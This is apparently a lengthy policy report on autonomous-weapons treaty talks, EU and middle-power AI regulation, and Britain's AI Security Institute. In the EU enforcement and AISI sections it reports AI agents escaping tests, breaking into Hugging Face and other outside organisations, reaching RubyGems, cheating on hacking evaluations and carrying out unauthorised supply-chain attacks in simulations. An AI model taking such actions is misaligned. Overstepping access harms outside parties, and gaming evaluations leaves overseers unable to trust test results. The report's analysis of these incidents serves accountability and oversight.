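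A large advantage of consensus is that the major military powers have accepted any rule that results. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban for years, the Pentagon dropped its opposition shortly before the final talks, and no army has since made such lasers a normal weapon. The ban was a success for smaller states. But armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, because they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, and they expect much more from autonomy.

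### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the person using a weapon understands how it will behave, knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and can stop it in time. An officer who approves a target every few seconds and cannot check any of them does not have this control.

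Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in one field within the next ten minutes, knowing that the software recognises tanks reliably and that no civilians are nearby. Nobody picks the individual tank, but the commander has made most of the important decisions. If the same drone patrols a province for a week, the commander can't know who will be near any tank it finds. Limits on time, area and type of target can therefore contribute as much to human control as a stop button.

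The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that a user's functional understanding of a system is a key part of meaningful human control. That understanding could be hard to achieve with modern AI, because even the people who train a large model can't always explain why it did something.

### Banning some weapons and restricting others

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning weapons designed or used to target people directly. An example would be a drone that searches a town and attacks anyone its software takes for a fighter. The laws of war protect fighters who are surrendering or badly wounded, and software could easily fail to recognize either.

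Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made gun that protects warships, is in the restricted tier. Once the crew switches it on, it can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without further orders, because a person would often be too slow. The ICRC would allow such weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as a missile or a tank, but not a bridge that an army is using. Other rules could limit where and for how long the crew may leave the gun in automatic mode.

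Both examples fit the description in the CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025). The description covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if someone set the type of target beforehand.

China has its own version of the two tiers. In a 2022 paper, it listed the basic features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to this kind would make them give up almost nothing.

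### The Dutch rolling text

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The wording was deliberately vague so that governments that opposed a treaty could help draft a text that might become one.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group. In 2024 he wrote a complete draft and revised it as the talks went on, so delegates called it the rolling text. The group discussed it in 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

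By September 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft had risen to 76, from 46 at the end of 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of these states are parties to the CCW, making up more than half of its parties.

A majority has no formal power under a consensus rule, and many of the supporters said little. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session. Thirteen wanted a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. In the final session, the most frequent speakers were Russia, the United States and South Korea.

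### The final session

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of talks left, in den Bosch circulated a shorter draft. A machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his reasons. He had removed a paragraph that relied on the word "shall" because some delegations considered it treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria regretted the removal, noting that the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. He had also softened a passage on understanding autonomous weapons so that it required only that understanding be possible, because understanding is difficult to ensure.

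Switzerland called this draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Brazil called more dilution "untenable". The United States and Russia got more deletions on the last day.

The Washington Post reconstructed the talks from documents and the accounts of three people familiar with them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Post's finding that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI. A longer summary for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan 谭, 2026), lists other deletions, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. The UN's cameras were off and campaigners had left the room. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations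 had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

Switzerland and Brazil accepted the result anyway, because the alternative was to end three years of work with no text, which would have troubled the United States and Russia much less. Under a consensus rule, the countries that mind failure least have more bargaining power, even when they are outnumbered.

The group adopted its report on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report describes autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and includes measures on risk reduction and accountability. It also requires "control and human judgment" so that the weapons' use complies with the law.

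The parties discussed the report a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking". Italy said that people could exercise such control directly or indirectly. Panama regretted that the report no longer included practical guidance on how to apply it. Turkey had already said, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase created no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control. So governments agreed that human control is necessary, but each can still decide for itself what counts as human control.

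### From the October proposals to the November decision

States then had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 22 October, 50 states, including France and Germany but not Britain, called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

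A day later Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Schialer was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China did not vote against it, but Løvold doesn't list the abstentions, so China may have supported the resolution, abstained or not voted.

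The previous year's resolution, which had 156 votes in favour, asked states only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted. Support therefore rose slightly even as the request became stronger. But states that voted for "an instrument" did not necessarily support a binding one. Jurist cites a count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one during the November conference.

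That conference began in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried.

| | Seven states | Peru | United States and Russia | Decision of 21 November |
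|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Negotiate | Discuss | "Elaborate by consensus" |
| Product | Draft protocol | Draft protocol | Voluntary guidelines | An instrument that may or may not be binding |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | Five years, in an American proposal | 2028 |

The smaller states did fairly well on timing, getting Peru's deadline instead of the five years that the United States had proposed, according to The Science Diplomat. The word "elaborate" also commits the group to writing a text, though the United States and Russia had voted against starting negotiations only three weeks earlier. The two powers gave up nothing on legal force. The group will recommend in 2028 whether its text should be a protocol or a non-binding framework, and either power can still block a protocol then.

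Participants disagreed about how bad the outcome was. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's view that the talks had collapsed. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the decision a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right.

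Some observers want supporters to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with landmines. Panama has mentioned a halfway option, Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties willing to negotiate on the draft as it stood before the September deletions could call one if they all wanted it, though by custom the conference would still work by consensus. Leaving altogether would probably split the supporters. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but has warned against moving the talks, and South Korea and India also want to keep them where the major military powers take part.

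### The American and Russian objections

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply to weapons that use AI and that it has seen no convincing reason for new ones. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could make these laws easier to follow. This argument has some merit, because a machine doesn't fire out of fear or revenge, and one that recognises an ambulance more reliably than a tired gunner would save lives. But Russia's record in Ukraine gives other governments little reason to trust its interpretation of those laws.

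The United States largely favours letting each state set its own controls in line with the laws of war. Its delegates say technical questions remain open, such as when a change to a weapon's software should trigger a new legal review. They asked for more meetings each year and for subgroups of specialists. The questions are real, although a government that wanted only to delay would make the same requests. France, which was willing to negotiate an instrument, also listed software changes among the subjects that needed more work.

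Electronic jamming gives armies another reason to object. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has a large advantage. Requiring that an operator always be able to call off a strike would ban many of these drones, including those of a country defending itself against invasion. A treaty could instead require armies to limit the area and type of target before launch, which the two-tier approach would allow.

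Verification is probably the most serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a pilot may be able to fly without one after a software update. A country that complied with a ban would have no good way to know whether its enemy had too. Supporters can answer that the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but that ban is much easier to keep because an army gains little by breaking it.

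None of this explains the September deletions very well. Tan reports that a Pentagon directive issued in 2023 contains provisions similar to several that the Americans helped to remove, including some on human judgment. If American forces already followed these rules, writing them into a non-binding document would have required little more of them. Washington may reasonably want to keep the policy without making it an international commitment, so that it can still waive it in an emergency. Or it may plan to loosen the policy. In June President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the new version by late September. How the new version treats human judgment will be better evidence of American intentions than the delegates' statements in Geneva.

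The United States voted with Russia, an adversary, and against most of its own allies, so the US–China rivalry doesn't explain the votes in any simple way. The two countries may each fear that obeying a rule alone would give the other an advantage, but both also want to keep outsiders from limiting their weapons.

### The REAIM summits

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea also tried a voluntary approach, starting a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Each government chooses whether to endorse the summit documents, so none has a veto.

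| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A more detailed blueprint | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | A list of 20 principles | 35 of 85 countries present | No | No |

The hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Israel attended but did not endorse the result. China stopped endorsing the summit documents once they became more specific. The United States endorsed the first two documents under President Biden and declined the third under President Trump, so the change of government may explain its decision better than the text does. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Ukraine endorsed the 2026 principles, as did both founders.

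At the Spanish summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The race models describe the same problem. A voluntary pledge does not solve it, because a government that signs gets no assurance about an enemy that does not.

In 2026 a UN text attracted more great-power support than an open-ended pledge, the reverse of what I would have expected. The consensus rule is probably the reason. The United States and China could decline the pledge in Spain without stopping anyone else, but a refusal in Geneva would have blocked every other state, which carries some embarrassment. Staying in the Geneva talks also let the Americans and Russians cut whatever they disliked, and they agreed to what was left.

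### Where the human-control wording came from

Leaders of the great powers now talk about human control quite often. Smaller states have promoted it for a decade, but the dates are weak evidence that they influenced those leaders.

The Pentagon required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in November 2012, before Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" and more than a year before the Geneva talks began. The September 2026 wording, "control and human judgment", combines the campaigners' term "control" with the Pentagon's "judgment" but omits "meaningful". American diplomats had long resisted "control" because it suggested that somebody must steer the weapon throughout, so their acceptance of the word is a small sign of the campaigners' influence. However, the text is non-binding and lets each country decide what control means.

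Wording about nuclear weapons seems to have spread in the other direction. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that people would keep control of decisions to use them. The REAIM blueprint used similar language in Seoul in September 2024, two months before Biden and Xi made their statement on the subject in Lima. The idea had come from nuclear powers, so the order of those last two events does not show that South Korea influenced the two presidents.

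Russia told the other parties in September that human control was an important way to ensure that weapons comply with the law, and that each state should choose its own form of control. A decade of talks may have made it awkward for any government to defend weapons that nobody controls. That awkwardness would be evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's standard. But the statement commits Russia to little, because Russia can describe almost anything it does as a form of control.

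Trump and Xi reached their Shenzhen understanding, about involving a human in launching major military operations, while the Geneva conference was still sitting. The conference could have influenced them, but they settled on a looser standard than the one diplomats there had been discussing, and no smaller state took part. The smaller states' clearest achievement was keeping the subject on the agenda until the great powers had to agree on a definition, though the definition hasn't yet changed what any of those powers builds or orders its forces to do.

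### What weapons rules would mean for frontier developers

Even a strong protocol would affect frontier developers only indirectly, because it would bind governments and cover complete weapons. A general model such as Claude isn't a weapon, though it could become part of one if an army connected it to a drone and let it choose targets.

Much of what armies want from frontier AI falls outside that description. If a model reads intelligence reports and suggests 200 targets, and an officer approves each strike, the system isn't autonomous under the December 2025 wording because a person has intervened. This is true even if the officer spends ten seconds on each target and can't check the model's reasoning. American forces used Claude in operations in Iran, but there has been no suggestion that it fired weapons by itself. The deleted requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI would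 have come closer to covering this kind of use.

A protocol could still affect developers through contracts. If the law required a weapon's users to be able to understand its likely effects, an army would need test results from the model's supplier. Frontier developers release new versions every few months, so an army that had to review every important change might keep an old model it had tested properly. The developer might then have to support that version for years. The paragraph on manufacturing could have led to more direct duties for developers, but in den Bosch removed it before the final day.

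The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests another use for a binding protocol. Anthropic had set its limits on autonomous weapons itself, so the Pentagon could punish the company for them and a competitor could offer to drop them. If the United States had joined a protocol with similar limits, the Pentagon could not lawfully have asked any supplier to ignore them, and a developer would have lost no business by insisting on them. American companies would then face less pressure to win military contracts by weakening their requirements for human control. But the United States would have to accept a binding rule, and the protocol wouldn't cover the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers, such as a model that helps a criminal make a biological weapon or escapes from its developer's control.

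## Accountability law outside the United States and China

A government can reduce the dangers that weapons rules leave out only by regulating the companies that build AI models, and it can do that for its own market without a consensus in Geneva. Many smaller states have started writing such rules, but most of the rules are voluntary or still in draft. Only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and in early December 2026 it was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic under that law.

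### Twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of these rules, covering the EU and 19 smaller states, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; banning certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. The researchers worked from the original texts, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

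Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have rules in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have rules in all four areas, but none are binding. Chile and Nigeria have only bills. South Africa has nothing in place after withdrawing a draft AI policy in April. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

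Most of the binding rules apply to people and companies that a regulator already supervised. In Brazil, one resolution governs how courts adopt AI, and another covers people who distribute AI-generated campaign material. An Australian standard binds suppliers of internet services. Rules like these can punish misuse, but they don't require developers to look for dangerous abilities before release. Across the sample, prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

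The percentages are only a rough guide. Schwab and colleagues counted each relevant section of a document once, so a long set of guidelines can outweigh a short, strict law. They acknowledge that basing their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act makes the EU look more complete. They studied texts rather than behaviour, and a company might follow a guideline from a ministry that awards large contracts while ignoring a law that nobody enforces.

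The finding about evaluation duties is more secure because a single counterexample would have refuted it. The team was most likely to find one in South Korea, where it had no one who read Korean fluently and relied on AI-assisted translation and an expert's check.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea and the EU are the only places in their sample where a binding duty to assess risks applies across the economy and reaches model developers.

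Article 32 contains the main duties for frontier developers. It applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

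An American developer that sells such a system to a million Koreans a day must appoint a representative in South Korea, who submits the developer's results to the ministry. If the ministry finds that the company has not done the required work, it can order the company to correct this. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

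Such a small fine would not influence a frontier developer. A public dispute with the Korean government might, since OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. But the ministry would have few grounds for a dispute, because the law doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or let officials test a model themselves. A company could therefore submit a thorough-looking assessment based on very little testing. Schwab and colleagues found Korean duties to report serious incidents only within particular sectors.

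### Brazil's bill

Brazil's main AI bill would go further than the Korean law. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk would have to test for foreseeable dangers and reduce them before release. The fine for a violation could reach 50 million reais, about $9 million, but no more than 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, so a developer with few Brazilian customers would face only a small fine.

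Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would also require AI providers to assess risks. If all four bills passed, six jurisdictions in the survey would have a general duty of this kind, up from two.

Other governments have borrowed from the EU. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that laws in South Korea and Vietnam, and bills in Canada and Brazil, share the EU's approach of regulating AI as a product that has to be safe. South Korea's fine, however, is too small to make companies take the approach seriously.

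### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks covered.

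The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model from theft. The Act also requires the provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. An efficiently trained model can be highly capable and still fall below this lower threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in use at any moment, multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This is about a third of the threshold, yet V3 competed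 with leading American models. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only if it recognizes the risk.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to turn the Act's general duties into specific steps. Under its safety chapter, a company must write a framework describing which risks it will accept. It must also test a model before release, normally with help from independent evaluators, and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

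The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The first report is due within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of most other serious harm.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

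The Act still binds companies that do not sign, but they have to demonstrate compliance some other way. They can also expect more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Signing doesn't prove that a company complies. Schwab and colleagues point out that only formal European standards can create a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet finished one for these models.

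A signatory still chooses its own risk limits, much as Anthropic does in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it must explain them to an office that can demand evidence and penalize the signatory. This makes the arrangement a form of accountability as well as a safety practice.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is more than €9 billion. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that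 the delay doesn't affect these powers.

The unit that polices frontier developers had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. In August the European Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). That is about one official per company, and the companies have far more engineers and lawyers. The AI Office says it still prefers to settle questions through technical talks with developers.

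The first serious cases arose during testing. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google reported a similar incident involving Gemini.

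OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

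Some evidence suggests that the Act has affected what companies report. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission could not yet impose fines at that time. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the July break-in. The Commission's approaching power to impose fines may have encouraged OpenAI to report, but so may Hugging Face's earlier public disclosure of the attack.

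### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can punish OpenAI or Anthropic for what happened during their tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", which makes it hard to apply to something the company has not yet sold.

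The Commission says a provider's duties begin with a model's large pre-training run and last until its retirement. On that reading, letting an agent escape from a test could be a failure to assess and reduce risk, even if the test was exempt. Without that reading, a company would have no duty under the Act to contain a model until the company was ready to release it, even though a model can be most dangerous before its safeguards are finished.

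The argument is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the attack happened after that release, the exemption for models not yet on the market should not protect OpenAI's testing of Sol. But according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

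Andrš argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The safety organisation Apollo Research also thinks there is a case for applying the Act once a company starts using a system internally. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, by the law firm Weil, gives two examples. If a financial company's staff use an in-house model to advise clients, the model counts as on the market because it is essential to a service the company sells. If employees use one only to draft internal reports, the Act does not apply. A research model that helped OpenAI run ChatGPT for European customers would resemble the first example, while one that OpenAI used only in experiments would be closer to the second.

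Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to collect data. That definition poorly fits an agent accidentally breaking into a real company, even though the break-in happens in the real world.

The Commission seems to have a reasonable case over Sol and a much weaker one over the unreleased model. Either company could challenge a penalty in the EU's courts, so a final ruling might take years, by which time the most capable models of 2026 would be obsolete.

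### Leicht's objection

The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the Commission could enforce a rule that American developers found really burdensome, even if it won in court. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that a company facing such a rule would turn to the US government for help, and European leaders would fear retaliation. Foreign technology rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, and AI now gets far too much attention for that.

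The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, gives him some support. The Commission opened a case against X under that law in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The US government then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring worse retaliation. But the Commission did fine X, so American anger doesn't always prevent enforcement.

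Leicht also thinks these efforts harm the people who support them. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, as Senator Cruz did. In smaller states, safety advocates may seem willing to use their country's influence for a global cause rather than its own interests. Leicht would rather they worked on defences against AI misuse, economic policy and the safe adoption of AI, where their governments have more control.

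This is a sensible use of their time, and a country that hardens its power grid against AI hackers benefits regardless of what OpenAI does. The claim about lost credibility is harder to assess. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws despite the complaints about European regulation, and Cruz would probably have opposed strict rules no matter who had proposed them first. Leicht gives a plausible account of how opinion works in Washington but doesn't measure how much support the safety movement has lost because of European rules.

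Leicht is also unsure that the EU's Code adds much to California's SB 53, since both make developers more transparent. But California said its law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, while Bastians and Herbosch argue that the EU's Act did. The Commission could also demand more documents when it found the first ones inadequate. EU law therefore adds something to American law, although nobody has yet shown that it has made OpenAI contain its agents better.

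### Splitting compliance by market

A developer might obey European rules only in Europe. The EU's data protection law spread partly because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and maintaining a weaker set for everyone else made little sense. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the documents the EU requires only for the EU. Building the model is the expensive part, so keeping two levels of paperwork adds little to the cost.

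Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the model itself. The survey also cites Iradukunda, who goes further and argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model throughout. Making a separate version for each market would be costly, so signatories would follow the Code worldwide.

Both arguments are right about some of the Code's duties:

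| Duty | Could a developer do it only for Europe? |
|---|---|
| Send the AI Office a report on each model | Yes, easily |
| Report serious incidents to European authorities | Yes, easily |
| Block dangerous requests with a separate classifier | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |
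| Keep agents contained during tests | No, because the tests happen before anyone buys the model |

The row on classifiers is a problem for Iradukunda's argument. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already differ only in their safeguards, so the company could presumably offer a third set of safeguards in Europe. It would have a reason to if the safeguards inconvenienced users, as the classifier it added in June 2026 did by also blocking harmless coding requests. If European rules required a similar classifier, Anthropic might switch it off for customers elsewhere who complained.

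Duties to secure and contain a model are much harder to limit to one market. A laboratory in San Francisco cannot use a secure test environment for its European customers and a less secure one for other customers. But these duties mostly concern what developers do before they sell anything, and the reach of the EU AI Act is most uncertain at that stage.

European paperwork could still spread because other countries find it useful. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) suggests that the AI Office require a standard summary of each evaluation, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had and what dangers they looked for. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could use the same summary instead of ordering their own tests. Developers would save money by preparing one file for everyone, and countries too small to pressure them would get better information.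 The summaries would make developers' claims easier to check, but would not by themselves make developers test more carefully.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Developers have responded to European rules in different ways. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Before restoring it, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training. It also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training.

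The age check and the form show how easily a company can limit some changes to one country or region. The new setting is the most likely example of a smaller state causing a worldwide change. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, denied that the Italian ban had prompted it and said the company had been working on it for months. That may be true, but the setting appeared three days before Italy let ChatGPT return, and the ban probably gave OpenAI a reason to finish it quickly. The dispute was about privacy and children's access, so it provides little evidence about whether a developer would give up a profitable ability because it was dangerous.

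A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta released models that could process images but withheld them from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The models released elsewhere were no safer as a result.

The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could produce a clearer case of European law changing what a developer does. If a company under investigation offers to change its practices, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter without a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators might restrict models' access to the internet until the developer has fixed its safety problems. OpenAI could hardly apply such a limit only to its European business, because the tests that went wrong were part of developing its models for every market. But OpenAI may already have tightened its test environments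 after its embarrassment in July. The Commission would need to obtain more than that, such as regular checks by outside experts, to show that European law had made the difference.

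## Britain, Singapore and the AI summits

The European Union can order a developer to hand over documents, while Britain and Singapore have mostly relied on offering skilled testers, a place to meet and a host that both Washington and Beijing will talk to. British testers have found weaknesses that American developers then fixed. Most of the big American developers published safety frameworks as a result of a summit in Seoul. Singapore got American and Chinese researchers to agree on which safety problems to study, but no developer has to act on their list.

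### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. The institute therefore depends on developers' goodwill.

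Developers have good reasons to cooperate with AISI. They get expert testing, and AISI notes that state-backed testers can draw on national security information. They also risk little, because AISI can't fine them or block a release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) repeats that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Developers would probably be more guarded with a regulator that could ban their products.

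In return, the developers keep a lot of control. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outside testers usually get access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and think today's best practice reaches only the first. Testers at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. They might learn that a model is good at hacking without learning whether the company protects its weights or follows its own safety framework.

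AISI still publishes results that developers are unlikely to welcome. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It also found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

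These measurements depend partly on how much computing power the tester lets an AI agent use. Standard tests set a limit, and AISI found that raising it changed how difficult a task the agent could complete. A government that relied on tests with low limits could therefore underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

AISI also gives away its methods. Other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. In June 2026 AISI published a guide to the rest of its system for organisations that want to build "their own AISI". Sharing its methods may be AISI's most durable influence, since others can keep using the software they have already copied.

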